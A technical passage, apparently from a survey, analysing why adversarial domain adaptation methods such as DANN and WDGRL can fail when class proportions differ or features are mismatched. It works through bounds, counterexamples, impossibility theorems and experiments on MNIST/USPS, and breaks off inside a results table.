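Wu and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of cats and dogs. Half of the source pictures show dogs, but only a quarter of the target pictures do. After perfect alignment, the classifier labels 500 of every 1,000 target pictures as dogs. Only 250 show dogs, so at least 250 cat pictures get the wrong label and accuracy is at most 75%.

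Reaching 75% accuracy requires the encoder to place every target dog among the source dogs, and the training loss doesn't ensure this. If the encoder placed all 250 target dogs among the source cats, the classifier would label 500 cats as dogs and all 250 dogs as cats, for an accuracy of 25%. The features would match just as well, and the source error would still be zero.

In the best case, all the errors fall on the class that has become more common, so a third of the target's cats are mislabeled and none of its dogs are. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026) describe a medical version in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*. If pneumonia is the more common condition in one hospital and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in another, alignment may match the features of pneumonia with those of cardiomegaly. Suppose 70% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia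 and 30% have cardiomegaly, and the second hospital has the reverse. A perfectly aligned model that makes no errors at the first hospital will misdiagnose at least 40% of the patients at the second.

The proof assumes nothing about the inputs, so it holds whether or not p(x|y) also changes. It holds even when some network could classify both domains perfectly. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that a perfect classifier's outputs are not aligned when the class proportions differ. In the example, a perfect classifier would label 50% of the source pictures and 25% of the target pictures "dog", and alignment removes that kind of difference.

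The same argument works when the source error is not zero. Let q be the share of examples that the classifier calls positive, which alignment makes equal in the two domains. The source error is at least |q − ρ_S| and the target error is at least |q − ρ_T|, so

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |ρ_S − ρ_T|

Changing q can move errors from one domain to the other but cannot reduce the total below the gap in class proportions. This holds for every classifier on the aligned features, so the best achievable joint error, J in the three-term bound, is also at least |ρ_S − ρ_T|.

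In the label shift row of the invented X-ray example, 20% of source patients and 80% of target patients are ill, so any perfectly aligned model has a joint error (source error plus target error) of at least 60%. The source-only model has errors of 16% and 34%, for a joint error of 50%. An aligned model that kept the source error at 16% would have a target error of at least 44%. Perfect alignment therefore causes negative transfer here unless the source error rises to at least 26%.

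The actual error would be higher than this minimum. Films in the example differ only in whether they show a shadow, and shadows appear on 20% of source films and 50% of target films. A single encoder can make the two feature distributions equal only by giving every film the same feature vector. The label classifier then does best on the source by labelling every film healthy, which gives 20% accuracy on the target.

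### More than two classes

With more classes, total variation distance measures the gap in class proportions. The total variation distance TV(P,Q) between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For class proportions, it equals half the sum over classes c of |p_S(c) − p_T(c)|, where p_S(c) and p_T(c) are the shares of class c in the source and the target.

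Suppose again that the features match perfectly and the source error is zero. The classifier then predicts class c for a share p_S(c) of the target, while a share p_T(c) of the target belongs to class c. The share it correctly assigns to class c is therefore at most the smaller of the two. Summing over all classes, the accuracy is at most the sum of min(p_S(c), p_T(c)), which equals 1 − TV. With two classes, TV is |ρ_S − ρ_T|, as in the two-class result. If the source error is not zero, the source and target errors sum to at least TV.

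A large gap arises when the target lacks some of the source's classes. Suppose the source contains the ten digits in equal numbers and the target contains only the digits 0 to 4, also in equal numbers. An aligned classifier still assigns a tenth of the target images to each digit, so it wrongly labels half of them 5 to 9. Its accuracy is therefore at most 50%, however similar the digits look in the two domains. Wu and colleagues used this design for their experiments on MNIST and USPS. In general, if the target contains k of the source's K equally common classes, again in equal numbers, accuracy is at most k/K.

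### Why the result covers all three methods

Wu and colleagues write the loss of an adversarial method as the source error plus λ times a distance between the source and target feature distributions, plus a regularisation term. The only property of the distance that their proof needs is that it is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The Jensen-Shannon divergence that DANN approximately minimises has this property, and so does the Wasserstein-1 distance in WDGRL.

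The proof also applies to ADDA, which gives each domain its own encoder. The first step uses only the source features, and the second uses only the fact that the target features have the same distribution, so it does not matter which network computed them. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* makes the same point in a corollary to its own lower bound and cites ADDA as an example.

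The result may be worst for ADDA, which freezes the source encoder and the label classifier before alignment. The source error therefore cannot rise to absorb part of the joint error, so all of the added error falls on the target. In the X-ray example, ADDA's target encoder could treat 40% of the shadow films as having shadows and all other films as clear, which would exactly match the source's 20% share of films with shadows. Target accuracy would then be 38%, compared with 66% for the source-only model.

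CDAN has the same limit, because matching its outer products of features and predictions also matches the features.

A real domain classifier has limited size, so it may miss differences between the domains. The argument still applies, because it needs only that the label classifier predicts each class equally often in both domains. The label classifier can itself serve as a crude domain classifier that outputs "target" whenever it predicts "ill". If the family of domain classifiers includes this one and none of them beats a coin toss, then the label classifier must predict "ill" equally often in both domains. DANN's theory requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label classifier, so reducing the best domain classifier to chance is enough to force the errors.

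These errors are also hard to detect from unlabelled data. On perfectly aligned features, a classifier predicts each class as often in the target as in the source, so the estimator by Lipton and colleagues gives every class an importance weight of 1, as if the class proportions had not changed.

### Two ways to remove a Wasserstein distance

Suppose an encoder maps every example of class A to one point and every example of class B to another, at distance d. The source is 50% A and 50% B, and the target is 10% A and 90% B. The label classifier labels every example correctly in both domains.

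The cheapest way to turn the target features into the source features leaves 60% of the mass where it is and moves the other 40% from B to A, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4d. This is positive, so WDGRL pushes the encoder to change an arrangement that is already correct. The distance can fall to zero in two ways:

- The classes can merge, so that d = 0. The label classifier can then no longer distinguish A from B, and its source error rises to 50%.
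- 40% of the target's mass can cross over from B to A. The classes stay a distance d apart and the source error stays at zero, but the target error is 40%.

If alignment moves a share s of the target from B to A, the distance falls to (0.4 − s)d and the target error rises to s. Each percentage point of the gap that alignment closes therefore lowers target accuracy by one percentage point.

Crossing over is possible only if the encoder can treat the two domains differently. Under pure label shift, images of class B look the same in both domains, so a shared encoder gives them the same features and can align the domains only by merging the classes, which raises the label loss by hurting accuracy on the source. When the domains look different, as renderings and photographs do, target examples can cross over without affecting the label loss. The total loss is then lower for the arrangement with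 40% target error than for the correct one, which still has the penalty of 0.4λd.

DANN's objective also favors the incorrect arrangement. In the correct arrangement, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target features equals the divergence between the class proportions, which is 0.147 bits for 50/50 and 10/90. The best domain classifier then has a loss of 1.71 bits. After 40% of the target has moved to the other class's features, the loss reaches its maximum of 2 bits, which is the value the encoder is trained to reach.

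WDGRL can also reduce the Wasserstein distance without causing errors by shrinking all the features, because the distance depends on their scale. Shrinking the features does not reduce the divergence that DANN minimizes.

### The Jensen-Shannon lower bound

In the same year, *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unlike the divergence itself, this square root obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Write D(Y) for the Jensen-Shannon distance between the source and target class proportions and D(Z) for the distance between the source and target features. The derivation has four steps:

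1. The distance between the source predictions and the target predictions is at most D(Z). A prediction computed from the features cannot carry more information about the domain than the features do.
2. Within one domain, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true and the predicted class proportions is at most their total variation distance, which is at most the error rate. The Jensen-Shannon distance between them is therefore at most √ε.
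3. Go from the true source proportions to the predicted source proportions, then to the predicted target proportions, then to the true target proportions. The triangle inequality gives D(Y) ≤ √ε_S + D(Z) + √ε_T.
4. For any two errors, √ε_S + √ε_T is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)). Substituting this and squaring gives the bound.

The result holds whenever D(Y) ≥ D(Z):

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D(Y) − D(Z))²

The original proof covers two classes and assumes that the input fully determines the label. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended it to any number of classes, to noisy labels, and to CDAN, assuming for CDAN that the label classifier assigns all probability to one class. The outer product of features and predictions then has a single non-zero block, whose position identifies the predicted class. The prediction is thus a function of the domain classifier's input, which is all that the first step of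 the proof needs. *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources* (2021) proves a related trade-off for several source domains, using the Hellinger distance (which compares the square roots of probabilities) instead of the Jensen-Shannon distance.

The table compares this bound with the one from the counting argument, for perfect alignment. The accuracy column assumes zero source error.

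| Source proportions | Target proportions | Highest possible target accuracy | Lowest joint error, counting argument | Lowest joint error, Jensen-Shannon bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25/75 | 75% | 25% | 2.4% |
| 50/50 | 10/90 | 60% | 40% | 7.3% |
| 20/80 | 80/20 | 40% | 60% | 13.9% |
| Ten equal classes | Five of them, equal | 50% | 50% | 15.6% |

For class proportions of 50/50 and 10/90, the Jensen-Shannon bound guarantees a joint error of at least about 7%, while the counting argument guarantees a target error of at least 40% when the source error is zero. In that case, the fourth step halves the bound, and stopping at the third step would give a target error of at least 14.7%. The rest of the difference comes from the second step, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between class proportions can be much smaller than the total variation distance. It is never larger, so under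 perfect alignment the counting argument always gives a bound at least twice as strong.

The Jensen-Shannon bound is also zero whenever the class proportions are equal, though aligned models can fail badly then too. It is not necessarily the tightest bound.

They also draw a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports, writing that when class proportions differ a lot, reducing the feature distance and the source error "will only increase the target error". The theorem shows only that the minimum possible joint error rises as the features get closer. A model whose joint error is 60% before adaptation can still improve a great deal while that minimum rises from 0% to 7%.

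### Approximate alignment

The counting argument also extends to imperfect alignment. If the features of the two domains are a total variation distance TV(Z) apart, then the shares of each prediction can differ by no more than that. Following the same route as in the Jensen-Shannon proof, with total variation distances throughout, gives

ε_S + ε_T ≥ TV(Y) − TV(Z)

where TV(Y) is the distance between the class proportions. The feature distance has a simple relation to domain classification. If the best possible domain classifier has an error rate e, averaged over the two domains, then TV(Z) = 1 − 2e. For 50/50 against 10/90, a best error of 45% gives TV(Z) = 0.1 and a joint error of at least 30%. At a best error of 40%, the joint error is at least 20%, and at 30% or below the guarantee disappears.

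*DisRFM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result under stronger assumptions. The paper studies graph domain adaptation, which transfers classifiers of networks such as molecules between datasets, and uses the theorem to argue against making whole domains indistinguishable. The theorem assumes two classes that are equally common when the two domains are pooled. The class matches the domain with probability 1 − η, where η is below ½, so when η is small, a different class dominates each domain. The most important assumption is that the features depend on the domain only through the class, which is label shift at the level of features.

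Under these assumptions, if the total variation distance between the source and target features is at most δ, then the distance between the features of the two classes is at most

δ / (1 − 2η)

and every classifier has a pooled error of at least ½(1 − δ/(1 − 2η)).

The proof rests on a short identity. Each domain's features are a mixture of the same two class distributions, in different proportions. Subtracting one mixture from the other leaves the difference between the class distributions, multiplied by the gap in class proportions. Hence

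distance between domains = gap in class proportions × distance between classes

When the gap is not zero, making the domains similar makes the classes similar by the same factor. The gap is at least 1 − 2η, which gives the theorem's first inequality. The second follows because the lowest possible error on two equally common classes is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the classes.

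The label shift row of the X-ray example satisfies all the assumptions if the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients. Here η = 0.2 and the gap in class proportions is 0.6. Before any adaptation, the distance between domains is 0.3, the difference in how often shadows appear. By the theorem, the distance between the classes is at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This equals the actual distance, since 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients have a shadow. The pooled error is at least 25%, and the source rule reaches this minimum because its errors of 16% and 34% average 25%.

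Suppose training then reduces the distance between domains to 0.06, so the best domain classifier is wrong 47% of the time. The classes can now be at most 0.1 apart, and the pooled error is at least 45%. The counting argument makes none of these assumptions and gives a joint error of at least 54% in the same situation, or an average of 27% per domain.

The result is stronger because it assumes that features depend on the domain only through the class. The encoder then cannot move target examples of one class to where source examples of another class lie, so it can align the domains only by merging classes. Real domains usually also differ in other ways, such as the scanner, the camera or the size of the graphs, and a network can use those differences to align the domains while keeping the class features apart. Wang and colleagues call their setting a toy model, and it is best read as describing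 pure label shift.

The assumption that the pooled classes are equal in size matters less, because the identity holds for any proportions. The assumption rules out a 50/50 source with a 10/90 target, since pooling them always leaves one class rarer than the other. In that case the class proportions differ by 0.4, so bringing the domains to within 0.04 of each other brings the classes to within 0.1, and the error on the balanced source is then at least 45%. On the target, a classifier could still get 90% right by always predicting the common class.

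### When the bounds apply

All of these guarantees depend on how closely the source and target features match, and adversarial training rarely matches them perfectly. The label loss works against merging, a small λ weakens the pressure to align, and training may stop early. With class proportions of 50/50 in one domain and 10/90 in the other, the Jensen-Shannon bound falls from 7.3% to 1.3% if a divergence of 0.05 bits remains between the features. The bounds therefore cannot be used to predict a trained network's accuracy without measuring how similar its features became.

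That measurement is difficult. If a trained domain classifier does no better than chance, the features may be aligned, or the classifier may be too small or badly trained to detect a difference. With WDGRL, a small distance may only mean that the features have shrunk. Calculating the minimum error also requires the target's class proportions, which are unknown when the target has no labels.

The bounds also describe whole distributions rather than finite samples. In a training batch of 64 source and 64 target examples, the class proportions differ by chance even when those of the full domains match, and the theorems do not cover how this affects training.

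A ceiling on accuracy guarantees negative transfer only when the source-only model is already above it. If the ceiling is 75%, alignment must hurt a source-only model that classifies 85% of the cats and dogs in the target correctly, but it could still improve one that classifies 55% correctly. The source-only model is more likely to be above the ceiling when class proportions differ greatly, because the ceiling is lower, and when the domains look alike, because the model is more accurate.

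## Why alignment can fail when class proportions are equal

When the source and target have the same class proportions, the counting argument no longer implies that a perfectly aligned model must make errors. Such a model can still misclassify every target example, because alignment controls how many target examples land in each region of feature space but not which ones.

### A counterexample in one dimension

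*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 belong to class 1. Each domain is therefore half class 0 and half class 1. Labeling inputs between −½ and 3/2 as class 1 and all others as class 0 classifies both domains perfectly, so the best joint error J is 0 for any family of classifiers that includes all intervals.

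Now let the encoder add 1 to source inputs and subtract 1 from target inputs:

z = x + 1 if x ≤ 0, and z = x − 1 if x > 0

Both domains now have features spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between them is zero. But the classes have ended up in opposite places. In the source, class 1 occupies the upper half of the features, and in the target it occupies the lower half. The feature z = 0.25, for example, comes from x = −0.75 in the source, which is class 0, and from x = 1.25 in the target, which is class 1. Whatever the label classifier predicts at 0.25, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same holds at every other feature value, so for every classifier h

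ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1

A classifier with no source errors misclassifies the whole target.

An encoder that sends target inputs to z = 2 − x would have worked, because it reverses their order and class 1 then lands in the upper half in both domains. The table gives the three terms of the bound for a classifier with no source errors, with intervals as the family.

| Features | Source error | ½ d | J | Limit on target error | Actual target error |
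|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 50%, depending on the classifier |
| Target shifted, z = x − 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Target reversed, z = 2 − x | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the original inputs, ½ d is 100% because two intervals can disagree on every source input and on no target input. Shifting the target reduces this term to 0 but raises J to 100%. A domain classifier can measure the divergence, but measuring J requires target labels. The two encoders have the same source error and the same feature distributions, so their training loss is the same, though one labelled target example would be enough to tell them apart.

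### Why a shared labelling rule can differ in feature space

The counterexample satisfies covariate shift, since a single rule p(y|x) labels both domains. The rule for features is an average of the rule for inputs. If φ is the encoder, then

p_T(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) p_T(x) / Σ p_T(x)

where both sums run over all inputs x with φ(x) = z. The source version has p_S(x) in place of p_T(x). Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that the two versions agree for all input distributions only if the encoder is invertible, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same feature. In the counterexample, z = 0.25 averages over −0.75 and 1.25. The source puts all its weight on −0.75 and the target puts all its weight on 1.25, so the probability of class 1 is 0 in one domain and 1 in the other.

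The X-ray hospitals are a milder example. In the covariate shift row, both hospitals have the same illness rates, 60% among patients with shadows and 10% among those with clear films. An encoder that discards the shadow gives every patient the same feature, and the probability of illness given that feature is 20% at the source and 35% at the target.

Johansson and colleagues also give an example with two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, where the label is 1 when x₂ is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The encoder can keep only one coordinate. Either choice gives features spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both domains and allows a classifier with no source errors. If the encoder keeps x₂, the target error is 0. If it keeps x₁, the classifier learns that negative values mean class 1, which is wrong for every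 target example. (The paper prints the same encoder for both cases, but the failing one must be x₁.) For example, x₂ might be the appearance of the disease and x₁ the type of scanner, if the source hospital used its portable scanner for ill patients and the target hospital used its own for healthy ones.

The same paper proves that the divergence between the domains is never larger on features than on inputs, and that J is never smaller. Both hold because the classifiers available on one fixed encoder are a subset of those available when the encoder can vary. With fewer classifiers, there are fewer ways to tell the domains apart, but also fewer chances to find one that works in both. Alignment therefore does not necessarily lower the bound.

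How much J rises in practice is unknown. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, say that any non-invertible encoder increases J. The inequality does not imply this, and an encoder that keeps only x₂ is a counterexample, since it is not invertible and leaves J at 0. Sicilia et al. also note that the effect is unclear in practice, and they assume in their analysis that J stays small.

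Johansson and colleagues propose a different bound, which isolates the lost information:

ε_T ≤ weighted source error + support gap + η

The weighted source error multiplies each source example's error by the ratio of target to source density at that example's features. The support gap measures how much of the target lies where the source has almost no examples. The last term, η, is the classifier's target error minus the error it would have if target features followed the source's labelling rule. In the one-dimensional counterexample, the weighted error and the support gap are both 0 and η is 1, so the failure appears entirely in η, the term that measures its actual cause. If the encoder is invertible, η is 0; otherwise, calculating it requires target labels.

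Invertibility is not a complete solution, because an invertible encoder cannot bring separate domains together. As a compromise, the paper suggests training the encoder with a reconstruction loss, so that a second network can recover the input from the features. The failing encoder in the counterexample is one-to-one within each domain, so a separate decoder for each domain would recover every input perfectly. The loss would penalize this encoder only if the domains shared a decoder that isn't given the domain, because the encoder maps both −0.75 and 1.25 to 0.25.

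### Encoders that match the wrong classes

A deep network can do far more than shift or reverse its inputs. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu et al., 2018) analyses an encoder with unlimited capacity and two domains that share no inputs. Suppose half of each domain is positive. The encoder can map all source positives to one point and all source negatives to another. It can then map any half of the target to the positive point and the rest to the negative point. Whichever half goes to the positive point, the feature distributions match exactly and the source error is zero. If that half is the target's negatives, every target prediction is wrong.

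With ten target examples, five of each class, there are 252 ways to choose the five that go to the positive point. Only one gives 100% accuracy, and the average accuracy across all 252 is 50%. Even if the encoder keeps each class together, it can still match target clusters with the wrong source clusters. With ten equally common digits, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the clusters, and a random match gives 10% accuracy on average.

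Shu and colleagues also found a gap in the usual argument from the three-term bound. For any fixed encoder that aligns the domains, the divergence is zero. But training searches over many encoders, and the divergence over the family of all classifiers built on aligning encoders is still 2, its maximum. This is because two such classifiers can label opposite halves of the target as positive, so that they agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. Requiring alignment therefore does not tighten the bound for the search as a whole.

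The same freedom matters under joint shift. By the counting argument, a perfectly aligned classifier with no source errors calls the same share of the target positive as of the source, ρ_S, although the true share is ρ_T. If a share s of the target is both truly positive and called positive, then

ε_T = ρ_S + ρ_T − 2s

The encoder determines s, and a sufficiently flexible one can produce any error in the ranges below without changing the training loss.

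| Positive share, source | Positive share, target | Lowest target error | Highest target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | 100% |

Above the minimum set by the class proportions, the error depends on which target examples the encoder matches with which source class.

Shu and colleagues tested whether this matters for real networks by training DANN to transfer from MNIST to SVHN, with the domain classifier attached to different layers. Attaching it to a later layer puts more layers in the encoder, which gives the encoder more freedom to rearrange the target data. The table omits two layers at which training was unstable. Its divergences are lower bounds estimated with a simple domain classifier, so the true divergences may be larger.

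| Layers between the aligned layer and the output | Jensen-Shannon divergence, at least | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 98.6% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 0.036 | 94.8% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 97.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 0.235 | 99.3% | 57.9% |
| 6 | 0.486 | 99.2% | 60.3% |
| 7 | 0.644 | 99.0% | 52.5% |

The closest alignment came with high source accuracy but poor target accuracy. The three most closely aligned models did no better than a source-only model, which reached 40.9% in the paper's main comparison. SVHN and MNIST have different class proportions, which must account for part of the loss. But for that difference alone to force accuracy down to 35%, it would have to be about 64 percentage points in total variation, far more than it is. Matching examples from different classes probably caused much of the rest, although the experiment did not measure this directly.

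The paper's remedy relies on the cluster assumption, that inputs form dense clusters, each containing a single class. It adds penalties that push the classifier's boundaries away from dense regions of the target data. When adapting from MNIST to SVHN, this raised accuracy from DANN's 60.6% to 73.3%. The paper chose its settings using 1,000 labelled target examples per task, which a user of unsupervised adaptation would not have.

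DANN often works, so something in practice must favour correct matches. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results on MNIST-M (MNIST digits placed over colour photographs) of more than 80% accuracy with adaptation and more than 55% without it. Shu and colleagues suggest that the limited size of convolutional networks and the behaviour of gradient-based training constrain the matching, but leave the theory as an open problem.

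### Limits on every algorithm

A better training loss cannot remove the ambiguity in general. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered any algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. They asked which assumptions guarantee that, with enough data, its target error will come close to the best in a given family of classifiers. They proved that neither of these combinations is sufficient:

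- covariate shift and a small divergence between the domains;
- covariate shift and a small J.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates both theorems and notes that the target error can exceed ½ with high probability.

The two-coordinate example from Johansson and colleagues shows why a small J does not guarantee low target error. Suppose that in one world the label depends on whether x₂ is positive, and in another it depends on whether x₁ is negative. The two rules agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift and have equal class proportions and J = 0, and an algorithm would receive the same data in both. Any classifier's target errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, so its error is at least 50% in one of them.

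Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct an example with small divergence by alternating source and target points along a line. Any interval then contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. With six points from each domain, ½ d is only 1/6, and it shrinks as the number of points grows. Every source point is class 0 and every target point is class 1, so a single-threshold classifier that labels the source correctly gets at least five of the six target points wrong.

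The earlier example has completely different class proportions in the two domains, but a small change makes them equal. Suppose the source is class 0 on the left half of the line and class 1 on the right, the target is the opposite, and a threshold can predict class 1 on either side. Each domain is then half class 0 and half class 1. Neighbouring source and target points have opposite labels, and a threshold can separate only one neighbouring pair, so J is still 5/6.

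The covariate shift assumption helps so little because it restricts labels only where the same input can occur in both domains. Two photographs are almost never identical, so nearly any pair of labellings is consistent with the assumption. Reweighting the source to resemble the target is not safe either. "Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" gives pairs of tasks with identical training data in which reweighting greatly helps in one and greatly hurts in the other.

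Domain adaptation can require an impossible amount of data even when the domains overlap. Ben-David's lecture slides, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012), present a theorem for domains in which every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. Even if the algorithm also knows a simple family that contains a perfect target classifier, in some cases the total number of examples must grow as the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 2³⁹². This is a worst case, and real images are much more regular. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, also found that most of these examples can be unlabelled target data, which proves that such data can help.

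### Conditions under which alignment works

An exact formula from Wu and colleagues separates the part of the target error that alignment removes from the part it leaves. Let r_S(z) and r_T(z) be the probabilities that the label classifier is wrong at feature z in the source and in the target. Then

ε_T = ε_S + E_T[r_T(z) − r_S(z)] + (E_T[r_S(z)] − E_S[r_S(z)])

where E_S and E_T are averages over source and target features. Perfect alignment makes the last part zero. The middle part remains, and it is at most the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules in feature space.

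*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* turns the same idea into an upper bound:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + d̃ + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|)

Here f_S and f_T are the probabilities of class 1 under each domain's labelling rule, and d̃ is a version of the divergence. The target error is at most the classifier's disagreement with f_S on the target plus the disagreement between f_S and f_T there. The first disagreement is at most d̃ larger on the target than on the source, provided that the divergence covers f_S. Under covariate shift, the last term, which measures the disagreement between f_S and f_T, is zero for the original inputs. The paper concludes that a small source error and matching input distributions are then enough for a small target error. That conclusion does not carry over to a learned encoder, because the last term can be positive after alignment. In the counterexample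 it is 1.

The paper argues that its bound can be tighter than the three-term bound, but its example does not show this. The example uses classifiers that output 0 inside an interval and 1 outside, and compares the bound's last term, ½, with a J of 1. But J is also ½, because the classifier with the interval from −1 to −½ makes no source errors and has a 50% target error.

Wu and colleagues go further in Theorem 4.3 and give conditions that rule out a wrong match. The theorem allows the target density in feature space to be up to 1 + β times the source density, so exact alignment is the case β = 0. Its main conditions are:

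- The encoder is L-Lipschitz, so two inputs at distance a have features at most L·a apart.
- The density limit holds for all but a share δ₁ of the target.
- Leaving out a share δ₂ of the source, the features of the two source classes are at least a distance Δ apart.
- Leaving out a share δ₃ of the target, every target input connects to an input that the source also covers, through a chain of inputs of the same class with steps shorter than Δ/L.

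Each step along a chain moves the features by less than Δ, so a chain cannot jump from one class's region to the other's. Since it ends at an input where the source labels have fixed the class, the target example at its start must be on the correct side. The bound is

ε_T ≤ (1 + β)ε_S + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃

If β = 1, the source error, δ₁ and δ₂ are each 1%, and δ₃ is 5%, then the target error is at most 14%.

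Their example has a source with small and medium-sized cats and dogs and a target with medium-sized and large ones. The medium-sized animals connect the large cats to the source cats. The authors acknowledge that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for domains that don't overlap, such as greyscale and colour images. A Lipschitz limit alone would not help there, because both encoders in the one-dimensional counterexample have continuous versions whose slope never exceeds 1. The wrong one is possible only because there is empty space between the domains.

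Overlap can also make alignment unnecessary. Ben-David's slides show that if covariate shift holds and every input is at least C times as likely in the source as in the target, then ε_T ≤ ε_S / C for any classifier. With C = ½, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2% without any target data. The guarantee is useful only when the source error is close to zero.

The table separates what a developer could estimate for each condition from what requires target labels or an assumption about them.

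| Condition | Can be estimated without target labels | Cannot be checked without target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small J on the learned features | Nothing | J |
| Similar labelling rules in feature space | Source error and feature distance | The difference between the rules |
| Little information lost, from Johansson and colleagues | Weighted source error, support gap, and whether the encoder is invertible | η, if the encoder is not invertible |
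| Connected classes, from Wu and colleagues | L, β, Δ, δ₁ and δ₂ | Whether the class stays the same along each chain |
| Overlapping inputs | C, in principle | Covariate shift |
| Cluster assumption, from Shu and colleagues | Whether boundaries avoid dense regions | Whether each cluster has one class, and which one |

Wu and colleagues' connectedness condition concerns the data, not the trained network, so an expert could judge before training whether intermediate cases link the two domains. Estimating densities and Lipschitz constants for a deep network is still difficult.

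### Matching features class by class

Recent theory has largely moved from matching feature distributions across whole domains to matching them within each class. If the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier's error on that class is the same in both, so neither reversed labels nor unequal proportions can cause an unexpected loss. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes one line of work that assumes the class distributions match in this way and another that starts from causal assumptions.

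Even when class proportions are equal, inputs within a class can be distributed differently across domains because the class contains different mixes of subgroups. For example, two hospitals could each have 50% ill patients but serve different age groups. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) studies a source domain that lacks one combination of class and background, such as a hospital with no data on healthy young patients. The paper argues that matching overall features can then bias predictions. It assumes instead that inputs with the same class and background have the same distribution in both domains.

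Matching within classes requires target labels, which an unsupervised method has to guess as pseudo-labels. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025), which concerns counting objects in images, gives an analysis that depends on the error rate of these pseudo-labels. It states that its analysis of conditional divergence does not by itself guarantee a lower target error. In the one-dimensional counterexample, the misaligned model's pseudo-labels are wrong for every target example, yet they divide the features exactly as the source labels do. Under those pseudo-labels, the two domains already match perfectly class by class, so training would not push the encoder to change.

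## Experiments that make class proportions differ on purpose

The accuracy ceilings proved above apply to models whose source and target features match exactly, which trained networks rarely achieve. To measure the loss in practice, researchers take data on which adaptation normally works, discard examples of some classes from one or both domains, and train again. Discarding at random changes the class proportions but not the distribution of inputs within each class, so any further drop in accuracy comes from the new proportions or from having less data.

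### Points in the plane

Wu and colleagues built the simplest of these tests, in which each example is a point in the plane. In the source, the two classes form tall, narrow clouds centred at (−1, −0.3) and (1, 0.3). The target swaps the two coordinates, so its clouds are flat and wide. The source is split evenly between the classes, but the target is 10% class 0 and 90% class 1. If the source and target feature distributions match exactly, a classifier that makes no errors on the source can therefore reach at most 60% accuracy on the target.

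| Method | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source-only | 89.4% ± 1.1 |
| DANN | 59.1% ± 5.1 |
| Wasserstein alignment | 50.8% ± 32.1 |

When the target also had equal classes, DANN and Wasserstein alignment both scored above 99%, and only the source-only model did worse. The clouds, the network and the training were the same in both versions, so the change in class proportions caused the failure.

With perfect alignment and no source errors, scores here can range from 40% to 60%. DANN's average was just below 60%, so on average it made only slightly more errors than alignment makes unavoidable. The spread of 5 points around that average means that some runs scored above 60%, so their features cannot have matched perfectly unless the label classifier also made source errors.

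The Wasserstein result is harder to interpret because accuracy varied so much between runs. Wu and colleagues' version is close to WDGRL, with the same loss but a gradient penalty that acts only on slopes above 1. If all five runs had aligned perfectly and scored between 40% and 60%, their standard deviation could not have exceeded about 11 points, but it was 32. Some runs must therefore have scored well outside that range, so the average of 50.8% is a poor summary of the runs. The experiment shows that replacing the domain classifier with a critic does not remove the problem, but the runs are too few and too varied to show whether Wasserstein alignment does better or worse than DANN.

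### Digits with half the classes missing

Wu and colleagues then tested transfer in both directions between 2,000 MNIST images and 1,800 USPS images, using LeNet, a small convolutional network. The source always contained all ten digits in equal numbers, while the target contained all ten, only 0 to 4, or only 5 to 9. When the target has only half the digits, a model that aligns the feature distributions exactly and classifies the source perfectly can reach at most 50% accuracy on the target.

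| Direction | Digits in target | Ceiling | Source-only | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 50% | 74.3% | 50.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 50% | 59.5% | 28.2% |
| MNIST to USPS | All | 100% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 50% | 69.4% | 57.6% |
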